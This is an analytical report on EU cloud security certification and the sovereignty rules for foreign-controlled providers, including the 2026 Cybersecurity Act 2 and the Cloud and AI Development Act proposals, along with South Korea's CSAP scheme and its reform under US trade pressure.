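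Eighteen companies, including Airbus, Deutsche Telekom and Orange, criticised the draft in an open letter, according to Agence Europe's *Several European industrial giants up in arms over latest version*. Orange half-owned Bleu, so it had a direct interest in a rule that favoured American technology run by European operators. A joint statement in Global Security Mag's *EUCS ensuring full transparency and protection for European cloud users* also rejected the ICPA. The signatories argued that without sovereignty requirements in the main scheme, the market would remain fragmented and sensitive data unprotected.

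They were right about fragmentation, because the Belgian plan deliberately left the choice to 27 governments. Their case on protection was weaker, since any government that wanted strict rules for its own sensitive data could still have imposed them. European providers would have lost a uniform advantage across the whole market. Some governments discussed bringing the clauses back, but by June 2024 that seemed unlikely, and ENISA did not publish a final draft.

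### Why a voluntary scheme could be blocked

The first reason governments fought for years over a voluntary certificate is that it might not have stayed voluntary. The NIS 2 Directive, the EU's main law on the security of essential services, already lets national governments require certified products. The Commission can also do so for whole categories of organisations whose security it finds inadequate. Germany's draft law of July 2024 to implement the directive would have allowed the interior ministry to impose such a requirement by order. A clause in the scheme could therefore have forced a hospital in Rotterdam to use a service from a European-owned provider.

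The second reason is that a European scheme replaces national ones. Under Article 57 of the Act, national schemes for the same services lapse on a date the Commission sets, and member states can't introduce new ones. Existing certificates stay valid until they expire. Under the March 2024 draft, France risked having SecNumCloud replaced by a certificate that Amazon could hold. The Act's preamble leaves room for national schemes on grounds of national security, but it was unclear how much French ministry or hospital data that would cover. The Netherlands had the opposite problem, since a scheme with the sovereignty clauses would have brought French rules into Dutch procurement. Germany and France had run C5 and SecNumCloud side by side for years without needing to agree, but a single certificate would have forced them to.

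The voting rules made a draft easy to block. ENISA first consults a group of national certification authorities, whose opinion does not bind it. The Commission then needs a favourable vote from a committee of member-state representatives, and under the Act it cannot adopt the scheme if the committee reaches no opinion. A favourable vote requires a qualified majority of at least 15 of the 27 states, together representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population.

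The eleven opponents of the clauses had about 23 per cent of the EU's population. They could have blocked the 2023 draft with Germany or any two other states. France, Italy and Spain had about 39 per cent, but needed one more state to block the 2024 draft because a blocking minority based on population must include at least four states. These calculations are hypothetical because no vote took place, but they suggest why neither ENISA nor the Commission hurried to put a final text before the committee, and why it mattered so much that Germany did not firmly side with either camp.

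The process made compromise harder. The national authorities in the expert group, such as ANSSI and the BSI, specialize in security and had no mandate to settle trade policy or decide how far Europe should depend on American companies. ENISA gave several versions only a limited release, so companies and members of parliament often had to work from leaks. Parliament and the Council could not amend the scheme or vote on it.

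Some members of the European Parliament proposed that the Commission adopt schemes as delegated acts instead, which would give Parliament and the Council more say. The amended Act keeps the committee procedure but lets the two institutions ask for information on a draft scheme every quarter and invite the Commission and ENISA to discuss it.

The cloud scheme might have been late even without the French sovereignty clauses. By January 2026 the Commission had adopted only one scheme under the Act, the one for hardware and software products. The schemes for 5G networks and digital identity had also stalled, and Digital Watch's *EU revises Cybersecurity Act to streamline certification* attributes this to complex procedures and limited transparency.

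The technical part of the scheme was not the obstacle. European standards bodies had written TS 18026, a technical specification for cloud security with three levels, according to Eurosmart's *European Cybersecurity certification scheme for Cloud Services and compatibility with EU regulations* (2025). ENISA had planned to move most of the scheme's security controls into such a specification and keep some requirements that explicitly mentioned the EU in the scheme itself. Governments could probably have agreed on the controls years earlier if they had been willing to adopt only those.

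### Could the 2019 Act carry political criteria?

Even with enough votes, the Commission might not have had the power to adopt the clauses. It would have adopted the scheme as an implementing act, which fills in the details of a law that Parliament and the Council have already passed. The EU's Court of Justice has held that the legislature must decide the essential elements of a subject, including anything that requires political choices. The Commission could therefore add a headquarters rule only if it was a detail of the 2019 Act.

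There is a reasonable argument that the Cybersecurity Act allowed the scheme to require independence from non-EU law. The Act requires every scheme to protect data against unauthorised access, and it does not limit schemes to technical matters. ENISA relied on a provision about the "high" assurance level, which calls for tests of "security functionalities at the state of the art", and counted such independence as one of these functionalities.

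Eckhardt and Hoffmann doubt that a company's address or shareholders are a functionality of its service, and point out that the Act refers repeatedly to technical specifications and standards. Their main argument is that a rule that could reshape the European cloud market and provoke retaliation from trading partners is a basic political choice, so the legislature has to make it. They also take the long quarrel between governments as confirmation that the choice is political, but that is less convincing, because governments quarrel over technical details too.

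National security was a further difficulty because the EU treaties make it the sole responsibility of each member state. ENISA nevertheless listed defence and national security secrets among the data for CS-EL4, so the top level was partly meant for data on which the EU could not legislate at all. No court has ruled on any of this because the Commission never adopted the scheme. On balance, Eckhardt and Hoffmann seem right about the headquarters and control rules, but the disclosure duties, and perhaps the rules on supervising remote staff, would have been much easier to defend as details of the Act.

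Eurosmart, an association of digital security companies, wanted the clauses back. In its mid-2025 paper *EUCS and the Future of Cloud Certification*, it accepted that the Act lacked provisions needed for a "High+" level and proposed to amend it. Article 54, which lists the elements of a scheme, would expressly allow non-technical requirements, including immunity from non-EU law at the top level, contracts under EU or national law, and a qualification process modelled on SecNumCloud. Eurosmart was more flexible on data location than ENISA had been at CS-EL4, and would have let providers keep data outside the EU in countries with equivalent legal safeguards.

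An amendment would have solved the problem of legal competence and made the argument public through an impact assessment and a vote in Parliament. It would not have produced agreement, because the Council would normally need the same qualified majority to pass it. Eckhardt and Hoffmann also wanted new legislation, but suggested that the Commission issue guidelines on "sovereign" cloud services in the meantime. By 2025 the Dutch government was also prepared to discuss a sovereign cloud, provided that political screening and technical certification were handled separately. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), published in January, would repeal and replace the 2019 Act.

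## The European Commission's 2026 proposals: separating security certificates from sovereignty levels

In 2026 the Commission proposed two laws that would separate the security and sovereignty requirements of the disputed cloud certificate. Under the Cybersecurity Act 2, proposed on 20 January, certificates would continue to cover technical security. The Cloud and AI Development Act, proposed on 3 June, would add a separate scale of four "Union assurance levels" for a cloud service's protection from foreign control, and public bodies would have to buy services rated on that scale. Parliament and the Council have to pass both regulations, so the legislature would make the political choice itself, as Eckhardt and Hoffmann had argued it must.

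The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) justifies separating security certificates from sovereignty levels on the grounds that certification can deal with technical criteria but is "not suited for addressing sovereignty concerns" that go beyond them. Belgium's 2024 compromise followed the same reasoning but left each government to write its own sovereignty rules. The Commission now wants one set of rules for all 27 member states.

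### A technical certificate that some companies cannot get

In *The Cybersecurity Act 2* (2026), the European Commission lists the stalled certification framework among the problems it wants to fix. The proposal would speed up the writing of schemes and let a scheme cover an organisation's overall security, which the Commission calls "cyber posture". Certification would remain voluntary, but a hospital, for example, could then use a certificate to show that it complies with the NIS 2 Directive.

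The same proposal covers what the Commission calls non-technical risks in the supply of hardware and software. The EU would identify countries that pose cybersecurity concerns. A company would be a high-risk supplier if it was established in such a country or controlled by that country, a company established there, or one of its nationals. High-risk suppliers could not obtain European certificates.

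If the EU listed a country and one of its citizens owned a Swedish firewall maker, the company's firewall could pass every laboratory test and still not get a certificate. The Commission's description of certification as technical therefore fits the requirements but not the rules on who may apply.

This control test is much narrower than the one in ENISA's 2023 draft, which treated all non-EU owners alike at the top level. Under the proposal, an American or Japanese company could hold a European certificate unless the EU listed its home country. The rule is also easier to apply, because an assessor can check a company's owners against a list instead of predicting what a foreign court might order. But it could make it harder for countries with different lists to recognize each other's certificates. If Japan certified a product from a supplier that the EU considered high-risk, the EU could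 use the Japanese test report but could hardly accept the certificate.

### The four assurance levels

A list of high-risk countries would probably not affect the companies that dominate the European cloud market, since they come from an allied country. By the Commission's count, three non-EU providers hold over 70 per cent of that market, a somewhat higher share than Richard's report gives. The share of EU providers fell from 29 per cent in 2017 to 15 per cent in 2022 and has not recovered. Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026) describes the second proposal as a response to this dependence and to a shortage of data centres.

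The criteria for the levels are in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). These are the main differences:

| Subject | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment | By the provider itself | Outside audit | Outside audit | Outside audit |
| Foreign control of the provider | Allowed, with one condition | Allowed, with measures against foreign access and disruption | Barred, unless the Commission has approved the country | Barred |
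| Staff | No general rule | In the EU; screened staff or EU citizens if the buyer asks | EU citizens working in the EU | Same |
| Technical support | Can come from outside the EU, with safeguards | Only from the EU | Only from the EU, by EU residents and firms free of foreign control | Same |
| Customer data | In the EU unless the buyer requires otherwise | Same | Same | Sensitive data in the EU without exception |
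| Security | State-of-the-art standards | "Substantial" certificate | "Substantial" certificate | "High" certificate |
| Foreign software | No general rule | Source-code audits of security components and a plan for replacing the software | Same | No foreign control over its development |

At every level, the provider must be established in the EU and keep its infrastructure there, although a level 1 buyer can agree to infrastructure elsewhere. A foreign-controlled provider at level 1 must also guarantee that its home country does not require companies to report software flaws to the authorities before anyone is known to have exploited them. China has such a rule, so the clause would probably exclude Chinese-controlled providers from every level without naming them.

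From level 2 upwards, the provider must also ensure that nobody uses data generated by the service to train an AI system run by a foreign company. The criteria do not cover hardware at any level, so a level 4 service could run entirely on American processors, even though its software would have to be free of American control.

The Commission borrowed its definition of control from the rules of the European Defence Fund, which define it as the ability to exercise decisive influence over a company. The definition has no fixed shareholding limits like SecNumCloud's, so a veto over strategy could matter more than a large stake, as in ENISA's 2023 draft.

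These criteria could change quickly. Article 16 requires the Commission to review them at least every 18 months and lets it amend them by delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects, normally within two months. This procedure is sensible for the rules on software inventories but harder to justify for the ban on foreign control, which is a political choice.

### Audits, recognition and objections

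For level 1, the provider checks its own service, publishes a statement of conformity and sends it with the evidence to the national authority where it has its main establishment. If the provider is a small or medium-sized company, every member state must recognise the statement automatically, without an authority checking it first.

Levels 2 to 4 require an independent audit, which the provider pays for. The suggested evidence covers every owner with at least 5 per cent of the capital or votes, each chain of companies up to the ultimate owners, and vetoes, board appointments, loans and long-term supply contracts. It also includes access logs, payroll records, network diagrams and source code. ENISA had doubted that certification bodies could assess ownership. Article 20 requires auditors to have "proven expertise" in auditing cloud services but does not require accreditation, although the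 Commission could add rules on competence later.

Article 20 also sets no condition on the auditor's nationality or ownership. An American-owned audit firm could decide whether a French provider is free of American control, and would see the provider's source code and shareholder agreements. The Commission evidently considered conflicts of interest a greater danger than foreign auditors. An auditor cannot have sold the provider related services in the previous year, and its fee cannot depend on the result.

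Another independence rule may be too strict. It bars a firm from auditing a provider if the firm has carried out an audit under the Act for that provider, or a connected company, in the ten years before the new audit begins. On a plain reading, a firm that audited one Orange service in 2029 could do the yearly reviews of that service but could not start auditing another Orange service until 2039. A provider with many services could therefore run out of qualified auditors.

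After the audit, the provider applies to the national authority for recognition. Suppose the Irish subsidiary of an American company applies for level 2 with a positive audit opinion. The Irish authority has 60 days to assess the evidence, or longer if it needs more information. If it is satisfied, it sends its draft decision and the evidence to the other member states' authorities, which have another 60 days to respond. If none of them objects or asks for clarification, the recognition becomes valid throughout the EU.

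If France submits a reasoned objection, Ireland has to reconsider its draft and tell the other authorities whether it stands by it, generally within 15 days of the end of the review period. If Ireland stands by the draft, France can refer the case to the Commission, whose decision is binding. Article 17 sets no deadline for that decision, so a contested application could take much longer than the four or five months of the ordinary procedure.

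A minority of governments could not block recognition, although it could have blocked the cloud scheme. France could object only if the service did not meet the criteria, so general distrust of American companies would not be enough. But the level 2 criteria require the provider to prevent foreign access to customer data, so France could easily base a valid objection on a disagreement about the reach of American law.

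Recognised services appear in a public register. Article 17 sets no expiry date for recognition, but the provider must report material changes, and an auditor reviews each audited service every year. If another country suspects a breach, it can ask the authority in the provider's home state to investigate, and that authority must answer within two months. Only the home authority can enforce the rules. Ireland, where Google and Microsoft have their European headquarters, could therefore become the main supervisor of American providers.

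### Deciding which level a public body needs

Each member state would have to carry out a risk assessment within a year of the Act entering into force, and at least every two years after that. Under Article 29, it would identify the public activities that matter for public order in essential sectors such as energy and health, and in areas such as defence, policing and the courts. It would then assign each activity to level 2, 3 or 4, considering the sensitivity of the data and the likely effects of foreign access or an interruption. Bodies whose activities are not identified in the assessment would have to use level 1 services.

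A public body that has to change provider has up to 12 months to do so. It can buy outside the scale in exceptional cases, for example if no recognised service meets the need or if compliance would be disproportionately expensive. These exceptions resemble the French ones and could become just as important if the supply of recognised services grows slowly.

Member states would only partly control the sovereignty risk assessment, although Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services* reported that it would remain within their competence. The Commission would set the method, and if it thought a government had chosen an inappropriate level, it could adopt an implementing act specifying another one. Article 29 applies even to national security, which the EU treaties make the sole responsibility of each member state. A government that disagreed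 with the Commission about its intelligence service's cloud would therefore have a good case for ignoring the implementing act.

For planning purposes, the Commission assumed that 70 per cent of public-sector uses would need level 1, 20 per cent level 2, 9 per cent level 3 and 1 per cent level 4. In a public water company, payroll, billing and stock management could use level 1. The systems that monitor the water and warn of contamination would be candidates for the higher levels.

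The evidence for these shares is thin. The Commission consulted three public authorities representing about 200 public buyers, out of an estimated 6,400 public bodies in highly critical sectors. It then checked the level 2 figure against SecNumCloud. France estimated that about 10 per cent of public uses needed stricter protection than SecNumCloud, and had designed the scheme for between a fifth and a quarter of the rest. That gives 18 to 22.5 per cent of all uses, which the Commission rounded to 20. The shares also count uses rather than spending, so a timesheet system counts as much as a national tax database. If governments assign many large databases to level 3, they could close much more than 10 per cent of the market to foreign companies.

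The higher levels may carry a smaller surcharge than SecNumCloud's 25 to 40 per cent. When the Commission compared six Amazon services in January 2026, the company's European Sovereign Cloud cost about 15 per cent more on average than its ordinary Frankfurt region. In real tenders for sovereign services, the Commission saw price differences ranging from 12 per cent more to 10 per cent less. None of these comparisons includes the cost of moving to a new provider, which might exceed the surcharge for a ministry with thousands of applications.

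### Three providers on the scale

The following three providers are hypothetical. A Dutch-owned company has its own data centres and runs mostly open-source software. A French-controlled venture runs cloud software licensed from an American company, as S3NS does. A German subsidiary of an American cloud company has separate data centres and staff in the EU.

All three could probably reach level 1. The German subsidiary could get some technical support from Seattle, provided it could trace and control what the engineers did. The Commission expects that the large American providers will generally qualify, since they already sell services that keep data in European regions.

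At level 2, the Dutch company has to meet requirements unrelated to its ownership. It would fail if it used a help desk in India at night, because all support must start and take place in the EU. The French venture would have to arrange source-code audits of the security components and block any remote function that the American supplier could use to disrupt the service. It would also need a documented plan for moving to other software if the United States restricted supply. S3NS already has access to Google's code, and the Commission expects ventures of this kind to reach level 2.

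The German subsidiary's position at level 2 is the most uncertain. It can have an American owner, but it must prevent that owner and the US government from obtaining data or interrupting the service. It could let customers hold the encryption keys, separate its network from the parent's and write contracts that forbid staff to take instructions from outside the EU. The suggested audit evidence goes further and includes proof that a foreign-controlled provider is "unable to comply, legally, technically and operationally" with foreign requests for data. But on the Cologne scholars' reading of the CLOUD Act, a US court could still order the parent to use its rights as owner. A lenient auditor might accept the technical barriers, but a strict one could reasonably refuse because a parent that can replace the subsidiary's managers can also change the barriers.

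The annexes' list of evidence for any foreign-controlled provider includes a Commission decision approving the provider's home country, although the level 2 criteria do not require one. The annexes also cite the wrong article for that decision, so its inclusion may be a drafting error. If it is intentional, the German subsidiary would be limited to level 1 until the Commission approved the United States.

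At level 3, the Dutch company would meet the ownership rule but would need EU citizens in every job involved in the service, so a British engineer who had lived in Amsterdam for twenty years would have to move to other work. A foreign-controlled subcontractor that might need access to classified or sensitive information could also disqualify the company. The French venture could qualify if the licence did not give the American supplier control over its business. According to a note in the annexes, joint ventures with foreign companies can qualify for "this level", apparently meaning level 3, but an auditor would still have to examine the supply contract. The German subsidiary would fail unless the Commission approved the United States.

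Only the Dutch company has a realistic chance at level 4. The French venture would fail because its American supplier decides how to develop the software and when to fix flaws, and the German subsidiary would fail because of its ownership. Even the Dutch company might have difficulty, since many open-source projects belong to American foundations such as the Linux Foundation. Anyone can copy and change open-source code, which reduces the foundations' power, but a small provider cannot easily maintain an operating system alone. Auditors would need guidance on whether the right to copy and change the code counts as effective control.

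### Which countries could qualify for level 3

Article 18 would let the Commission approve "associated third countries", whose companies could then apply for a level 3 audit. If Japan were approved, a Japanese-controlled provider would still need EU citizens as staff and measures against access from Japan, and a Japanese audit would not replace the European one. Article 18 would relax the rule that every non-EU owner counts as foreign, but it would fall well short of mutual recognition of certificates.

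A country has to meet six conditions. The EU must have found that it protects personal data adequately. Its laws must not give it control over the provider that conflicts with EU rules on access to non-personal data. It must not be able to make the provider interrupt its service or apply sanctions, unless EU law or a member state's law accepts the measure. It must have no measures that impede the supply of the provider's latest technology. The last two conditions are an open market for European cloud services and equivalent access to public contracts.

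The Commission has not assessed any country under the proposal, so one can only estimate the results. The United States, Japan and the United Kingdom all have data-protection findings. The American finding covers only companies that join a particular framework, and the Commission would have to consider whether that is enough. Japan's covers private businesses, and the United Kingdom's is broader.

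The United States would have difficulty meeting the condition on access to data. EU law accepts a foreign order for non-personal data if it rests on an international agreement. Otherwise, the foreign legal system must require specific and reasoned orders, and a court there must be able to review objections and consider interests protected by EU law. A CLOUD Act warrant for one suspect's files might satisfy much of this, but surveillance under section 702, which does not require a judge to approve each target, would not. Section 702 has lapsed, which could help the United States meet the condition once collection has ended, if Congress does not renew the law.

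The United Kingdom's Investigatory Powers Act raises a similar problem because it allows ministers to issue secret notices to companies abroad. In early 2025, the government reportedly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted backups. Japan has no surveillance statute as broad as section 702, but a May 2025 law allows the government to collect some international traffic data to detect cyberattacks. The Commission would have to examine how that law affects cloud companies.

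Read literally, the conditions on interruption and technology would exclude all three countries, since each has laws on sanctions and export controls. The exception for measures that EU or member-state law accepts would cover sanctions the EU shares, such as many of those against Russia. It would not obviously cover American sanctions against judges of the International Criminal Court, which the EU opposes. American export powers are also a practical concern. Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans* notes that a leading American AI model was abruptly suspended nine days after the Commission published its package. Japan and Britain have used such powers less aggressively against European customers, but the test in Article 18 is which measures a country has in place, regardless of how often it uses them.

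On trade, Japan and the United Kingdom have agreements with the EU that cover public contracts, which gives them a reasonable case. American federal and state purchasing rules make equivalent access harder to establish. These two conditions have little to do with whether data is safe. A country with excellent privacy law would fail if it reserved government cloud contracts for its own companies, so approval would partly reward a country for opening its market.

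The United States would therefore probably fail. Japan looks like the strongest of the three candidates, provided the Commission reads the conditions on sanctions and exports flexibly. The United Kingdom would first have to justify its surveillance powers. The Commission discussed its policy options with Japan, Switzerland and the United Kingdom while preparing the proposal, so it may have had countries like these in mind. A committee of member states would vote on each approval and could block it by qualified majority, so the old argument about which countries are trustworthy could return with each vote.

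### Discriminatory, or too weak?

European Parliament Research's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) reports that several European organisations support the Act, while critics, mostly from outside the EU, consider it discriminatory and worry about market access. Hogan Lovells' *The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* describes the approach as based on risk and procurement "rather than excluding non-EU providers".

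Both descriptions fit parts of the proposal. Foreign-controlled providers can reach level 1 on almost the same terms as European ones and can try for level 2. At level 4, the Act excludes them however well they protect the data. This is discrimination by ownership in the ordinary sense, even if there is a good reason for it. The Commission relies on a public-order exception in the World Trade Organization's procurement agreement, and its case is easier to make for a police database than for everything a government might assign to level 3.

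The Act would also give European suppliers a milder advantage, separate from the sovereignty levels. In tenders for innovative cloud services and AI systems, public bodies would have to award points for contributing to the European technology industry. The Commission suggests a maximum of 15 points out of 120, which could decide a close contest even though the proposal says the criterion should not be decisive.

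The opposite objection is that the Act would preserve the status quo. On the Commission's assumptions, American-controlled providers could compete for up to 90 per cent of public uses, and for 70 per cent they would need little more than the services they already sell. The Commission criticises these tailored services because they "do not address the core sovereignty issues", including the reach of foreign law, yet it would recognise many of them at level 1. A town council could easily take an official "Union assurance level" to mean that American courts cannot obtain its data.

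Supporters can reply that level 1 sets a minimum for public bodies that currently have none, and that most of their systems do not need protection from foreign intelligence services. This is a good argument for systems such as a town's parking permits, but it is less convincing given the Act's aim of reducing dependence, because a buyer that moves from an American company's ordinary service to its level 1 service depends on that company just as much.

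Level 2 could weaken the incentives that France created. SecNumCloud's ownership limits pushed Google to work with Thales, and the Commission treats level 2 as suitable for roughly the same uses as SecNumCloud. If auditors accepted an American company's own subsidiary at level 2, the company would have less reason to let a European operator run its software and inspect the code. How strictly auditors read the rules on foreign access may therefore matter more to the French ventures than the ban at level 3.

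European cloud providers mainly welcomed the common audit and joint purchasing, according to the European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2026). They hope that audits will end "sovereign-washing", the advertising of services as sovereign without proof. A provider that sells to public bodies in several countries may now have to satisfy different national rules, so a single recognition would especially help smaller companies. Public bodies also wanted clearer guidance on protecting data in critical uses. Non-EU providers asked the Commission to keep the market open, including for public contracts.

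The Commission assessed the economic effects before asking for a vote, which at least answers one complaint from the cloud scheme dispute. The European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2026) records that the Commission's internal review board approved the assessment in May, on the third round, and asked for further improvements.

### The timetable and the cloud scheme

Neither proposal had become law by early December 2026. Parliament and the Council had both called for stronger digital sovereignty before the Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act, but that does not settle how they will treat foreign-controlled providers. The Council needs the same qualified majority that made the cloud scheme easy to block. This time, however, governments and members of Parliament can amend the text, for example by moving the ban on foreign control to level 4 or requiring auditors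 to be European.

The institutions aim to finish negotiating the Cloud and AI Development Act by the end of 2027. Most of its rules would apply a year after it enters into force, so the Commission expects them to take effect around early 2029. Ministries would have 12 months to change providers after the first risk assessments, so some might not have to move until 2030.

The European cloud scheme is still not in force either, but the Commission says work on it "will resume". The technical requirements are ready, and the remaining step is to turn ENISA's candidate scheme into an implementing act, which the Commission expects to take much less time than negotiating a new law. Under the new Act, a service would need the scheme's "substantial" certificate for sovereignty levels 2 and 3 and its "high" certificate for level 4. Until the scheme is in force, providers could use national certificates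 or, where no national scheme exists, show that they meet the highest available security standards.

Moving sovereignty into another law should make the technical scheme easier to adopt, but the timing matters to France. If the cloud scheme replaced SecNumCloud in 2027 and the assurance levels took effect in 2029, France would wait two years for a European rule against foreign control. The Commission can prevent this by setting a later date for the national schemes to lapse. Unless it commits to doing so, France would still have a reason to oppose a purely technical certificate.

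## South Korea's cloud certificate and pressure from the United States

South Korea kept American cloud companies out of most of its public sector for years without any rule about ownership. It did so through its Cloud Security Assurance Program (CSAP), which regulates how a provider builds and runs its service. The Korea Internet & Security Agency created the program in 2016 and audits the providers, and the science ministry is responsible for it. A March 2022 amendment to the cloud computing law turned the program from administrative guidance into a legal requirement, according to the *2024 National Trade Estimate Report on Foreign Trade Barriers*. The Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR), which negotiates trade for the American government, publishes this list of complaints about other countries every year.

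The requirement applies to central, provincial and local public bodies, with very few exceptions. After getting the certificate, a provider also has to pass a security review by the National Intelligence Service (NIS), Korea's main intelligence agency. Many of the criteria are ordinary, such as access control, protected buildings and continuity of service. The law firm Hwawoo's overview, *클라우드 컴퓨팅 서비스 보안 인증제도(CSAP)*, counted 114 certificates in force in 2024.

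### Four rules that kept foreign providers out

The most expensive rule was physical separation, which required a provider to serve public bodies from equipment and networks that no other customer used. Cloud computing is cheap largely because customers share machines, and providers normally keep those customers apart with software, which is called logical separation. Physical separation improves security because an attacker who rents space from the same provider can't use a flaw in shared software to reach a ministry's files. But to comply, an American company would have had to build a second, smaller cloud in Korea for a single group of customers.

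The provider also had to keep data and backups in Korea, and the staff who operated and managed the service had to work there. The fourth rule required providers to use encryption products certified by the NIS, which certified only those using ARIA and SEED, two algorithms developed in Korea. The objection was that hardly anyone outside Korea uses these algorithms, not that they were weak, since both conform to international standards. The large American clouds use the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which is common worldwide.

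Microsoft could have met all four rules without selling any shares, but it would have needed a special product for Korea. For years the large American providers evidently thought the market too small to justify one. In November 2022 the president of Google Cloud Korea said the company would get certified if the government changed the rules, as Lee reported in *Google Cloud "Innovation in Public Market with CSAP Mitigation"*.

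### Three tiers from 2023

The government had begun reviewing the scheme in August 2022. It wanted to open the scheme to foreign providers and planned to use FedRAMP, the American government's cloud authorisation programme, as a benchmark. Critics at a National Assembly forum that November argued that the change would help only overseas companies and could hand them sensitive public data, according to Lee's *Cloud Security Certification Relaxation Benefits Only Overseas Operators*.

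In January 2023 the government divided public systems into high, middle and low tiers by importance. BSA's *Updated Concerns Regarding Korea's Cloud Security Assurance Program (CSAP)* (2026), a letter to the US Trade Representative from the American software lobby, explains that the low tier covers only open data with no personal information. A public library could put its catalogue on a low-tier cloud, but would need a middle-tier one if it added borrowers' names. Since most public systems hold some personal data, the low tier is a small part of the market.

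The low tier relaxed only the physical separation requirement. Providers could separate public customers by software, but they still had to keep data and staff in Korea and use Korean encryption. USTR's 2024 report, however, lists physical separation as a low-tier requirement too. BSA is probably right that this requirement no longer applies, because its members have been through the process and conceding the point weakens its complaint.

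Even this small change was enough to bring in the largest American companies. Microsoft announced a low-tier certificate for Azure's Korean region in December 2024, according to Asia Economy's *MS Obtains 'Ha' Grade Certification for Cloud Service Security Authentication System*. Google also obtained one, and Amazon Web Services (AWS) was the last of the three to do so, in 2025, according to Han's ZDNet Korea article *문 열린 외산 클라우드, 발 묶인 공공시장* (2026). By June 2026, public buyers could order 14 infrastructure services built on the three American clouds through the government's digital purchasing system, many of them from Korean resellers. The Korean companies Naver Cloud, NHN Cloud and KT Cloud, which had middle-tier certificates, still led the market, and no American provider had got beyond the low tier.

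### The American complaints and the 2025 trade commitment

USTR raised the scheme with Korea in June and November 2023, after the tiers had been introduced. It complained that providers needed at least a middle-tier certificate to participate meaningfully in the government's digital projects. Its 2026 report, published on 31 March, added a section on AI infrastructure that criticised a May 2025 tender for advanced AI chips and cloud services, according to Asia Economy's *Three More Pages on Korea's Digital Barriers* (2026). The science ministry had limited that tender to Korean companies, so in this case Korea did openly use nationality as a criterion. Asia Economy's *What the US Overlooks While Criticizing Korea's Digital Barriers* (2026) reports that a ministry official later cited special circumstances.

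Koreans who defend CSAP see it as protection for public data. An April editorial in Financial News (2026) called the certificate and physical separation "minimum safeguards" and rejected the American charge of technology protectionism. That argument is reasonable for physical separation of police or defence systems, but it is much harder to make for a rule against AES, which other governments accept for very sensitive data.

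The two governments published a joint statement on trade in November 2025. According to USTR's later summary for Congress, Korea committed to ensuring that its laws and policies on digital services do not discriminate against American companies. Asia Economy's *USTR* (2026) quotes the summary, which gives network usage fees and online competition rules as examples and does not mention cloud certification. The United States could argue that CSAP is covered because it is a policy on digital services. Korea could answer that CSAP does not discriminate, because Naver has to meet the same four rules as Amazon. BSA evidently did not think the commitment settled the matter, because in February 2026 it was still urging USTR to obtain "explicit and enforceable commitments" on CSAP.

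### The 2026 transfer to the intelligence service

On 20 April 2026 the science ministry and the NIS announced that a single NIS review would replace both the certificate and the existing review for public-sector clouds. Digital Today reported that the new system would apply fully from the second half of 2027, after a one-year grace period. Existing certificates will remain valid until they expire. A committee of outside experts and people recommended by the ministry will check whether the NIS's results are fair. For private customers, the ministry plans to merge a voluntary cloud certificate into its general information security certification.

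BSA had opposed the transfer two months earlier. It expected an intelligence agency to be less transparent and pay less attention to trade obligations, and it pointed out that American companies had already spent heavily on low-tier certificates. These concerns about the process were sensible, but the rules the NIS then drafted would open the market further.

The NIS consulted ministries on its draft in August and presented it at a conference in Seoul on 17 September. Bang, also of ZDNet Korea, reported in *국정원, 보안 제품 국가·공공기관 납품 문호 확대* (2026) that the draft replaces the three tiers for systems with three grades for data: classified, sensitive and open. The main changes concern the sensitive grade, which corresponds to the old middle tier and includes personal data such as names and resident registration numbers.

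| Rule | Low tier since 2023 | Middle tier since 2023 | Sensitive grade in the 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation from other customers | By software | Separate equipment for all systems | Dedicated hardware for systems that hold data, software for the rest |
| Location of data | Korea | Korea | Korea |
| Location of operations staff | Korea | Korea | Can be abroad, on conditions |
| Encryption | Korean algorithms | Korean algorithms | AES and other international standards also accepted |

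The draft would also accept security equipment with an international Common Criteria certificate, where the NIS now requires its own verification. According to Bang, the rules for the top and bottom grades would stay the same. Taken literally, this means a website with open data would need Korean encryption while a database of personal records would not, which is unlikely to be the intention. In September 2024 the NIS said it would relax the encryption rule up to the middle tier, so the final text will probably relax it for both the bottom and middle grades.

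The most disputed change concerns the control plane, the systems a provider uses to create servers, manage accounts and set up networks. These systems currently have to be in Korea and physically separate. Under the draft, AWS could run them from another country as long as the NIS could still do its security work. Korean providers told Han (*공공 클라우드 외산 문턱 낮아지나*, 2026) that this would penalise them for having built separate systems under the old rules. They also asked how Korean officials would investigate an outage that began in a foreign control centre. The second objection is stronger because a control plane also contains account details and a map of the customer's infrastructure.

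Classified data would still be barred from ordinary commercial clouds. It would have to stay in facilities the public body controls, in a public-private cloud like the one at the government's data centre in Daegu. The draft would exempt some other services from the review, including commercial generative AI services, Korean or foreign, that handle only public information. The NIS also tests AI models for safety and plans to test AI agents, according to Bang's *국정원 추진 9대 사이버보안 정책* (2026). The same intelligence agency would therefore assess both the cloud and some of the AI that runs on it.

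### Trade pressure or domestic demand?

Choi's report for the Korean newspaper Electronic Times, *국정원, 클라우드 보안 개정* (2026), attributes the opening to the trade conflict with the United States and to the growing demand for cloud services as public bodies adopt AI. These two explanations predict somewhat different reforms, so both the dates and the content are worth examining.

American pressure dates back to at least February 2023, when the US Chamber of Commerce wrote to the science ministry about CSAP, according to *South Korea's Cloud Service Restrictions* (2025) by ITIF, an American think tank. BSA attributes the NIS's 2024 promise on encryption to lobbying. In July 2026, a month before the NIS consulted ministries on its draft, a US House committee found Korean regulatory practices discriminatory, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-South Korea Bilateral Trade Relations* notes.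 But American complaints have been so frequent that almost any Korean reform would have come soon after one. The USTR report of 31 March 2026 cannot have prompted the transfer announced three weeks later, because BSA had already described the plan on 25 February.

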